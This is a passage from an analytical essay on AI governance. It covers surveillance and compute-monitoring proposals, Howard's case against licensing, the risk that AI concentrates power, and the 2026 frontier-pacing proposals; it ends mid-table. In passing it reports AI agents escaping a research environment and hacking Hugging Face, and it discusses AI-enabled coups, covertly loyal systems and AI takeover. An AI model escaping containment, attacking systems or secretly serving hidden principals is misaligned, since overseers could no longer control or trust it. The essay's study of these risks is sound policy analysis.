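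Bostrom also warns that such a surveillance system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make everyone else more guarded. A world government taken over by a bad ideology or a special interest might never let anyone try an alternative. Yet a panopticon would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off, though he admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests a design that works only when several independent parties consent, and argues that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

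Bostrom calls his vulnerable world hypothesis a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that other considerations could outweigh. Nautilus overstated this conclusion when it reported him as arguing that universal surveillance is the only defence against a global catastrophe. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of him, accepts the weaker reading. Bostrom estimates what the cameras would cost but not the harm of tyranny, and he deliberately says almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance because they are already well known. Anyone deciding whether to build the system would still need to compare the chance that it prevents a disaster with the chance that someone uses it to rule permanently.

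How far the argument applies to AI depends on where the danger arises. If any owner of an ordinary computer could use a model to design a pandemic, governments might have to watch everyone. If the danger comes only from training the largest models, they might need to watch only a few companies.

### Howard's argument against controlling models

Jeremy Howard wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licensing for the most capable models. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI or Google.

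Howard observes that these models are general-purpose tools, like computers or pens, so nobody can guarantee they will never do harm. If a regulator insists on a safe model, the company can comply only by keeping the model itself from the public and offering a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The company's own staff would still have the full model, which they could study, retrain and use to build better ones. The more powerful AI became, the greater their advantage over everyone else, including the governments that were supposed to regulate them.

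Rival companies and states would then try to steal a model or train their own. Howard put the cost of training at about $100 million in 2023, which most governments and the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. To stop them all, a state would have to control computing. But gaming computers also contain the processors that train AI, and volunteers could link their machines over the internet, so Howard concluded that effective control would mean surveillance of personal computers. A board that licensed frontier models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

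He had already written, with Lazar and Narayanan in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), that history suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. He proposes regulating what people do with models instead. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, people who caused harm would be liable, and governments would secure dangerous equipment such as machines that print DNA.

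The argument is strongest against people who expect AI to become extremely powerful, because exclusive access to such AI would itself be dangerous. If AI does not become that powerful, licensing is unnecessary. The argument's account of when harm can occur is weaker. Howard says that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it, but the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a research environment. Howard could count running a model in research as a use, but then rules on use would have to cover what developers do inside their own laboratories.

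Liability also cannot cover every harm. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that some harms are too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, which is a reason to act in advance. Several of them worked at OpenAI, so they had an interest in the rules they discussed.

### Calling AI a threat to survival

In 1998, the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how people come to accept controls they would normally reject. They called the process securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) applies the theory to AI in the United States, the European Union and China. It explains that, under this theory, an issue becomes a security matter when people successfully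 present it as one, not when it meets an objective condition.

Max (2025) explains in *High vs. Low AGI* that an attempt at securitization, or presenting something as a security threat, succeeds only if the audience accepts it. His example is American officials' effort to present Europe's use of Chinese AI hardware as such a threat, which European companies that have had good experiences with the hardware may resist.

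Securitization theory predicts that officials who persuade the public of an extinction threat will gain powers outside the normal process of making and reviewing rules, but it does not predict which powers. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* argues that this depends on each country's existing institutions, and that the theory alone explains little about how a declared threat turns into policy. Bostrom's paper gives an extreme example of a persuaded public. He writes that after bombs had destroyed a few great cities, there would probably be strong support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

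Congress has passed no law in response to the extinction warnings. If the declared threat is losing to China, the exceptional measure might be suspending safety rules. The theory also cannot show that a warning is false, because officials would describe a real threat to survival in the same way. But it does give a reason to ask what powers a warning would justify, who would hold them and when they would end.

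### What the monitoring would cover

Most proposals for enforcing limits on AI focus on compute, because AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues describe ways to track these chips and what people do with them, though they don't endorse every method.

Researchers at MIRI, the non-profit that wants a global "off switch" for AI, went further and drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would have banned DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, which they estimate took about 4 × 10^24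 operations to train. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than that of 16 H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

These proposals would affect different people and reveal different things about them:

| Measure | Whom it covers | What the authority sees | Does it reach private individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-sale records | Makers, sellers and buyers of AI chips | Who owns which chips, and how many | Not if it leaves out gaming cards and other consumer hardware |
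| Data-centre registers | Owners of large computing clusters | Where each cluster is and how powerful it is | No |
| Checks on cloud customers | Customers who rent large amounts of compute | Who they are, which chips they rent and for how long | Only if the threshold is low |
| Chip location checks | Anyone who holds AI chips | Where the chips are and whether someone has moved them | Possibly, if the authorities search for hidden chips |
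| Inspection of training runs | AI developers and data-centre operators | What the chips are computing | Indirectly, if the machines also hold customers' data |
| Limits on research | Researchers | What they study and publish | Yes |

The first three can be narrow. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report very large clusters. It also called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers who rented enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues say that this much compute would have cost at least $100 million, and their figures for chip speed and rental price imply about $520 million. No private individual rents on that scale, but Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold that looks high today could cover much of the AI industry as companies use more compute.

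Location checks give the state more power because it has to track chips after they are sold. Under the MIRI draft, intelligence agencies and police would look for chips using supply records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Sastry and colleagues also discuss building a digital licence into each chip, which the regulator would renew periodically. A chip without a valid licence would slow down or stop. They warn that officials could abuse such a switch and hackers could take it over.

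Inspection can reveal the most. Cloud companies already know how many chip-hours each customer uses, and network traffic patterns can help distinguish training a model from running one. Inspecting the computation itself could expose trade secrets and personal data. Sastry and colleagues call crude versions of such inspection "potentially disastrous" for this reason, and hope cryptography will let inspectors confirm compliance without seeing anything else. The MIRI draft would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

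The limits on research are the hardest to confine to large companies. Scher and colleagues want them because better algorithms could defeat a cap on compute, and would enforce them partly through interviews and whistleblowers. They describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted, but one person with a notebook can devise an algorithm, so enforcement means finding out what individual scientists are working on. Bostrom's hypothetical ban on nuclear physics would face the same difficulty, and he expected the secret to get out.

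Both groups concede that their proposals could concentrate power. Scher and colleagues say the treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the present course carries more. Sastry and colleagues write that control over compute could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and that companies might try to capture the regulator. They also discuss an idea that would go well beyond monitoring, a "compute reserve" in which governments would buy most or all of the leading chips and decide when to release them and to whom. They recommend leaving out consumer hardware, reviewing thresholds at least once a year and giving people a way to challenge decisions in court.

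### Whether watching a few large sites is enough

Supporters of monitoring reply to Howard that it need not involve personal computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. They also judged in 2024 that training a model across huge numbers of scattered gaming cards was not yet technically feasible, though nothing fundamental ruled it out. If they are right, Howard was wrong to think that controlling frontier training already required surveillance of everyone's computer.

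The reply weakens as training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and used it to estimate that better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by about six every year. At that rate, a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26/6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23, in three years.

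At the chip speed and rental price that Sastry and colleagues used, the cost of that training run would fall from about $520 million to $2.4 million. Very few organisations can spend $520 million on a single model, but many startups and some university laboratories could afford $2.4 million. A regulator who wanted to keep everyone below the same level of capability would have to monitor all of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a paper on how to make such monitoring work, also says that the amount of compute monitored must either start large or grow over time. It adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, which makes the problem worse.

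The MIRI treaty would start with very wide monitoring, but gains in training efficiency would still make that monitoring less effective. At the same chip speed, 16 H100s running continuously would take almost seven years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small unmonitored group could not easily break the ban. The 4.6 × 10^23 operations in the example would take about three years. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the group could train a model with the same capability in about six months after a fourth year of progress, and in about a month after a fifth. The treaty therefore needs limits on research as well as on chips.

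The sixfold rate is uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.22, based on the falling price of running open-weight models, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. After three years, the capability would still need about 3 × 10^24 operations at a rate of 3.22, and more than 10^25 at a rate of two. Monitoring would have to widen at either rate, but a slower rate would give governments years longer to prepare.

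Small developers may also benefit less from better algorithms than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. At 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms might have produced only a twentyfold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the whole field. The sixfold rate might therefore slow as the compute needed shrinks. This is limited reassurance, because 10^23 operations is still ten million times more than the 10^16 used in the small runs.

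Regulators could avoid ever wider monitoring by raising the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for these runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, a threshold of 10^26 operations today could rise to about 1.25 × 10^28 in three years while regulators went on watching only a few companies. Sastry and colleagues similarly argue that the most capable models will probably still come from a small number of developers, as long as adding compute keeps improving the models.

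A moving threshold, however, gives up control over older capabilities. By the third year, a model with the capability that needed 10^26 operations at the start would take about 27,000 times less compute than the new threshold, and many people could train one without any check. That is acceptable if a model is dangerous mainly because it is ahead of everyone else's, as it might be in a contest between hackers and defenders with similar tools. It is much less acceptable if the model could help someone make a pathogen, because better models would not make it any less useful for that.

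The remaining hope is that defences improve before dangerous capabilities become cheap. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the largest and most closely monitored computers to prepare for what people will later be able to do on unmonitored ones, for example by finding and fixing software flaws or improving protection against disease. Howard also relies on defenders, but wants them to have full access to the best models from the start. He argues that most people would use AI to protect others, and that society is safer when its experts do not depend on a few companies.

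Either plan could work for threats that defenders can block at a reasonable cost. In Bostrom's example of easily made nuclear weapons, defenders might never be able to do that. If AI makes a weapon like that possible, raising the threshold each year would postpone the choice between widespread surveillance and accepting the danger. The extra time would help only if someone used it to find a defence.

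## The case that advanced AI itself concentrates power

Jeremy Howard opposes licensing because he thinks whoever holds the strongest models could dominate everyone else. Many researchers who warn of AI catastrophe see the same danger but think it would arise even without licensing. They argue that a capable enough AI would let a government, a company or a small group do without many of the soldiers, officials and workers it now needs. Power would then move towards whoever controlled the AI, even in a free market. If they are right, a country cannot keep power dispersed simply by leaving AI unregulated.

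### From rogue AI to obedient AI

Existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would qualify. Most early writing on AI catastrophe was instead about a system that escapes human control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists such a dictatorship, alongside bioterrorism, as a possible result of malicious use. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, which published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI that year.

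They also raised the surveillance objection themselves, writing that governments afraid of terrorism might watch everyone closely and keep AI for a trusted minority, and that this could become an "overcorrection" leading to a totalitarian regime. They also worried about locking in today's values. If people in the 1960s had trained powerful AI on the views of their time, it would have had worse moral defects than today's systems, and many people would have seen no problem.

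Other work considers the risks that would remain if safety research succeeded. Much of that research aims at alignment, getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI might seize power for itself, while an aligned one would give unprecedented power to the people who control it, and "no human can be trusted with that amount of power". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats misuse of aligned AI as a separate catastrophic risk, which it defines as one of at least 100 million deaths or something morally comparable. It adds that society might prevent such misuse for years and still suffer it later, when the technology or the people in charge change.

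Two publications from Forethought, a research group in Oxford, developed the idea in 2025. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examined how a small group might use AI to take over a state. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treated concentrated power as one of several challenges that would follow if AI took over scientific research. They think this would more likely than not produce at least a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), argued that people could lose control of their institutions without a coup or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

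In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar case in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He ranked the groups he feared might use AI to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admitted that the last was "somewhat awkward" for him to say. AI companies lack a state's legitimacy, he wrote, but they own or control data centres, know more than anyone about using frontier models, and could use their products to manipulate millions of customers.

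Amodei had some reason to leave his own industry off the list, so he deserves credit for including it. But he put it last, and his first proposed remedy was to stop selling chips to China, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

People can fear that AI will concentrate power without believing that it will go rogue. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the arguments of people who are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. Eight speakers on the optimistic side argued that the danger comes from people misusing AI, not from AI acting on its own. Seven on the pessimistic side argued that concentrated AI would let a few actors monitor and control whole populations.

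### How AI could shift power

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators need a coalition of supporters, who can desert them. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but special forces commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An army and bureaucracy of machines that obeyed one leader would remove that check.

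Kulveit and colleagues argue that advanced AI would weaken another check on governments. A government that recruits soldiers and police from the population has to avoid harming that population too badly, or its own forces may turn on it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that totalitarian governments have often fallen at moments of weakness, such as a dictator's death. An AI administration could continue after the leader died, and its operators could restore it from a copy if it changed.

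AI bought by a state has these effects only if it obeys its operator even when the operator breaks the law. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) suggest that a very powerful AI should follow moral or constitutional principles that override its instructions, for the same reason that soldiers should refuse illegal orders. But the people who choose those principles might be the same people the principles are meant to restrain.

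In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar share Howard's worry about developers' exclusive access to their newest models. If AI were speeding up research, a lead of a few months might be worth as much as a lead of several years is now. They also worry about systems openly loyal to the head of an institution, and about systems that secretly serve someone while appearing to serve everyone. They propose safeguards against each of these risks, including rules on how companies and governments use AI internally. Amodei suggests that companies could publicly promise not to let one person use large amounts of compute without accountability.

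Economic advantages might also compound. Training a human expert takes years, while a company that owns a capable AI can make another copy for the cost of the computing power. The company can then use the earnings to buy more chips and run more copies. If AI can design its successor, the leading company's next model may arrive sooner than its rivals'.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model to show when a small lead would grow. Two economies follow the same growth curve, with size e^(t^n) at time *t*, but one is further along the curve by a fixed amount *c*. The ratio between them is

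R(t) = e^((t + c)^n − t^n)

If *n* is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio never changes. With *c* = 1, the leader is always about 2.7 times as large. If *n* is 2, the growth rate rises over time and, with *c* still 1, the ratio becomes e^(2t + 1). The leader is 2.7 times as large at the start, 20 times at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2.

In this model, then, compounding growth lets a leader pull away only if the growth also accelerates and the follower's lag stays constant. If the follower halved its lag in each unit of time by copying methods, hiring staff or buying better chips, the ratio would reach about 5.8 at *t* = 1, then fall to 4.2 at *t* = 2 and 2.7 at *t* = 3. The outcome depends heavily on how fast knowledge and equipment spread. The technical lead has changed hands repeatedly, as R Street reported, so *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes too far when it says that AI's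 advantages "systematically eliminate competition over time".

A leader could also slow its followers down. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it might buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, file huge numbers of patents, or use its influence over regulation to secure its position. The last of these would be entry-barrier capture, so people who fear concentrated AI have their own reason to worry about who writes the rules.

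The remaining mechanism concerns ordinary people's bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is institutions' dependence on people. States that relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers had reasons to educate them and give them political rights. In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy.

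If AI did most of the work, wages would fall as a share of income and the state would collect more of its taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which draw revenue from sources such as oil and depend less on taxpayers. Such a government could ignore its citizens with few consequences. Amodei also worries that the implicit social contract of democracy might stop working if the economy no longer depended on most people's labor.

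People could lose power to AI without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions might lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that keeps human officers in charge might fear losing a war. Companies that profit from automation could then spend the money persuading governments to allow more of it. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose influence over the economy and the state. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

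### Who gains power, and whether the AI obeys

These accounts describe quite different events, although all of them concern concentrated power or the loss of it.

| Account | Who gains power | How quickly | Does the AI obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Governments and companies that control AI | Not specified | Yes |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | A leader, officials or people inside an AI company | Suddenly | Yes, though perhaps not the person it appears to serve |
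| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A country, a company or one person | Within years of AI taking over research | Mostly |
| Amodei | States, AI companies and the very rich | Probably within years | Yes, in his discussion of tyranny and wealth |
| Katzke and Futerman | The state that wins a race, and a few people inside it | Suddenly | Only if the state keeps control of it |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly AI systems, with no human winner | Gradually | Individual systems may, but institutions stop serving people |

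Better alignment would reduce some of these dangers but do little about others. A more obedient AI is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to someone planning a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might lose influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, because owners would compete to replace people with AI. The researchers concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

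The difference between state and corporate power is also less clear in practice than in the table. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 experts, describes a hypothetical case in which the three largest private AI companies sell personal data to a government, which uses it for surveillance. The companies gain money and the government gains control without either needing to overthrow the other.

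### Why winning a race might not save democracy

Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The usual reason for trying to build it before China does is that a Chinese victory would spread dictatorship. Katzke and Futerman use this argument's own assumptions against it. The argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even states with nuclear weapons, and that governments know this.

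On those assumptions, they say, a country has to avoid three dangers to win. A rival that expects to lose everything may attack data centres before the system is ready. If the country avoids war, it may lose control of a system that could defeat any army, especially if it built the system in a hurry. And if it keeps control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens that their country has over its enemies, so democracy would depend on their goodwill. A race would make this worse because the country would have to build the system quickly and secretly, with little public oversight.

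The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and remained a democracy, which shows that military supremacy abroad is different from control at home. An atomic bomb cannot police a city or collect taxes, so an American president still needed millions of people to run the country. Superintelligence might do that work too. The danger of concentrated power at home therefore depends on how much of the state AI can run.

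People who favour a race can reject the argument by denying that superintelligence would be decisive, but they would then lose much of their reason to hurry. A more plausible reply is that American democracy might survive an American victory but would not survive a Chinese one. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't refute this, because it supports a mutual agreement rather than letting the other side win.

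They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better if *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11 percent.

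How easy cooperation looks depends heavily on these numbers. If leaders thought winning alone was worth 9 instead of 2, they would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other side would cooperate. If they valued it above 10, they would race regardless. The model explains why inspections would help two governments that already fear the consequences of winning. It cannot establish that governments have this fear, and a ruler who expected to control the system personally might value victory very highly.

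Amodei draws a different conclusion from similar fears. He wants democracies to lead in AI and use it to contain dictatorships, but with limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda. He also worries about a drone army that a handful of people could operate. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would leave too little time and openness to establish such limits.

### How concentrated AI is now

The best current data cover compute, which different companies make, own and use. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, uses sales, company accounts and data-centre records to estimate who owns AI chips. The table combines these estimates with others from Epoch AI and with manufacturing figures from Stanford HAI (2026), an institute that publishes an annual AI index.

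| What the figure measures | Who or where | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | TSMC, a Taiwanese company | Almost all |
| Supply of the world's AI compute | Nvidia | Over 60 percent |
| Ownership at the end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71 percent |
| Ownership at the end of 2025 | Chinese companies | Just over 5 percent |
| Location of compute added since 2022 | United States | 72 percent |
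| Location of compute added since 2022 | China | About 10 percent |
| Use at the end of 2025 | Five leading AI developers | Probably under half |

Ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five American companies' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent less than two years later. Google owns about a quarter of the world total. These figures depend on estimates of who bought which chips, and on a conversion between chip types that may not match the chips' actual performance.

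The companies that train the best-known models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates of how much computing power each company was using at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of H100 chips. These are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta and 0.6 million for Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have used the most.

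Another Epoch AI estimate put OpenAI's total at around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute, which is a large share for one company but far from a monopoly. That share is growing, because OpenAI's compute increased about 17-fold in two years, while Stanford HAI's figure of 3.3-fold annual growth implies that the world's increased about 11-fold. Developers that rent compute from a competitor are also vulnerable. Anthropic, for example, gets much of its compute from Google.

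AI is much more concentrated by country than by company. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* attributes 82 percent of the compute added since 2022 to the United States and China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries, where nearly four-fifths of people live. China's share appears twice as large when compute is counted by location rather than by owner, partly because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

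Investment is even more lopsided. *US vs China*, an anonymous tracking website and so a weaker source, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures exclude direct state spending, which matters more in China. The revenue gap is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. OpenAI alone has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

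Higher spending has not produced a proportionate lead in ability. The same website, using data from Stanford's index, reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from at least 17.5 percentage points in 2023 to 2.7 in early 2026. Stanford HAI also describes a small open model that matches one with nearly 90 times as many parameters on several tests. These comparisons cover only released models, so they do not show how far ahead a company is with a model it keeps for itself, which is the lead that worries Davidson and his co-authors.

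Amodei writes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2 percent of American output, equivalent to $600 billion today, and that Musk had roughly $700 billion. He thinks AI could create fortunes in the trillions. The comparison shows that wealth is unusually concentrated, but it is poor evidence that AI is the cause, because Amodei himself says that most of AI's economic effect has yet to arrive.

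### Whether concentration would be a catastrophe

Rockefeller's case also shows that a society can correct extreme concentration. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of his company, Standard Oil. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Someone who predicts either must explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it.

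Courts need people to enforce their judgments, strikers need an employer who depends on their work, and voters need soldiers who will not help a defeated president stay in office. AI that replaced all those people could disable several of these checks on power at once. This argument is serious for AI that can do nearly all human work, including police and military work, but weak if the only evidence is that five companies own most of the chips, since governments can still tax, regulate or split those companies.

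How close the world is to the stronger case depends on further progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If machines stopped improving while they still needed many people to work with them, those people would keep some leverage. One reason to take this possibility seriously is that workers' share of American income stayed stable through a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do new ones, whereas AI may learn the new tasks as well.

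Losing economic leverage might not lead directly to losing political power. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court their votes, although these voters rely on courts and officials to honour their rights. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and it still needs workers. These examples suggest that strong institutions can outlast some loss of economic leverage, but they do not show what would happen if those institutions no longer needed people.

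Hendrycks and colleagues accept a separate objection, that spreading powerful AI widely could be as dangerous as concentrating it. Like Bostrom, they worry that when many people have a dangerous capability, the least cautious of them decides the outcome for everyone. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skills and access to create new pathogens, and fear that AI could greatly increase that number. They propose restricting the most dangerous systems, putting them under democratic control and using no more monitoring than necessary. That is a reasonable aim, but it relies on the same governments they fear could abuse AI.

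Power can also stay concentrated even when access to AI spreads. Amodei raises the possibility that several countries could have equally good AI, so that none could conquer the others, but each could still use it to repress its own people. Within a country, anyone might be able to download a model while only a large company could afford to run a million copies of it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) finds a similar problem with data. Making information public takes it out of private hands, but may mostly benefit whoever has enough compute to exploit it. The paper proposes that the people who produce information bargain over it together.

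Critical scholars object to warnings that AI companies might one day dominate society. By AI Now's reasoning about AGI, such warnings describe power the companies already have as a future possibility. Amodei's ranking is open to this criticism. He puts AI companies below states, but states rent data centres and buy models from companies, so the two can gain power together.

The objection is fair when applied to accounts that begin with superintelligence. It applies less well to the account by Kulveit and colleagues, in which corporate lobbying and the replacement of workers are early steps. Hendrycks and colleagues also start from the fact that companies have long lobbied against limits on their power. Amodei says that wealth may already be weakening citizens' influence, and he criticises the close ties between technology companies and the American government.

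The two camps could therefore agree on some present measures, such as taxing AI profits or stopping a dominant cloud company from cutting off a competitor. They would find it harder to agree on breaking up the largest American AI companies. A critic of corporate power could support a breakup for its own sake, while someone who thinks democracies must stay ahead of China would worry that it might end their lead.

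## The case that safety rules restrain the largest firms

A legislature could limit the power of the biggest AI companies without breaking them up, by writing rules that bind only the most advanced developers and exempt their challengers. Dario Amodei defended such rules in an August 2026 reply to the investor Gavin Baker, who had warned that regulation would hand AI to a few companies and politicians.

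Amodei wrote that people in Silicon Valley tend to treat regulation, regulatory capture and concentrated power as the same thing, while many people elsewhere think regulation restrains companies and helps ordinary citizens. He finds both views too simple, and thinks his critics underrate how much fair procedures can spread power. He wrote that institutions at their best "vest power in ideas rather than people".

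Amodei also thinks AI would concentrate power even without regulation, because models improve as developers spend more compute on them. Open-weight models help a little, but anyone who downloads one still needs chips to run it, so much of the advantage goes to the companies with the most chips. If he is right, the leaders would stay ahead without rules, but a legislature can write a rule that applies only to them. He pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller developers and to the tests that Anthropic has recommended to the federal government, which are stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. He said that pacing only the very best models would hurt the frontier laboratories' business and help challengers, including those that release open-weight models.

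Amodei has an obvious stake in this, but people without one also think rules can restrain AI companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) attacks Amodei's plan but agrees that regulation changes what companies find profitable, and he expects the worst outcomes from an unregulated race for customers and investors. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that disclosing AI systems' errors and independent actions would have an important effect on companies' behavior. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) calls for binding rules for frontier developers because he considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

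### The pacing proposals of 2026

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed the ones that mattered. By June he thought the dangers were clear enough to justify a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four risks and protect it from political favouritism, because he doubted that either governments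 or companies could safely have full control of AI.

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Altman said the industry might have to pace AI development so that society had time to protect itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that companies could be close to automating AI research and that competition discourages any of them from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberate pacing.

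The statement had 1,171 signatures at one early count and 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a much younger company that a barrier to entry might be expected to hurt. Schulman's signature is some evidence against the charge of capture, but not much, because the signatories did not ask for any particular rule. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted governments to prepare a way to slow AI, but did not ask anyone to slow it yet.

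In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the whole internet. He proposed three steps to pace frontier development: outside evaluators working inside each laboratory, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach an understanding with China.

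The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, joined Altman, Musk and Hassabis in supporting Amodei's proposal, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Nvidia sells the chips that companies need to develop AI faster, so Huang's objection is no more disinterested than the proposal.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Parekh says the principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but they would not affect all of those companies equally.

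| Principle | What a law would require | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Every frontier developer, even one that never sells the model |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or testers it licenses, with power to block a release or a training run | Every frontier developer, and also the government, which would have to follow a set procedure |
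| Embedded evaluators | Outside inspectors with roughly an employee's access | Every frontier developer |
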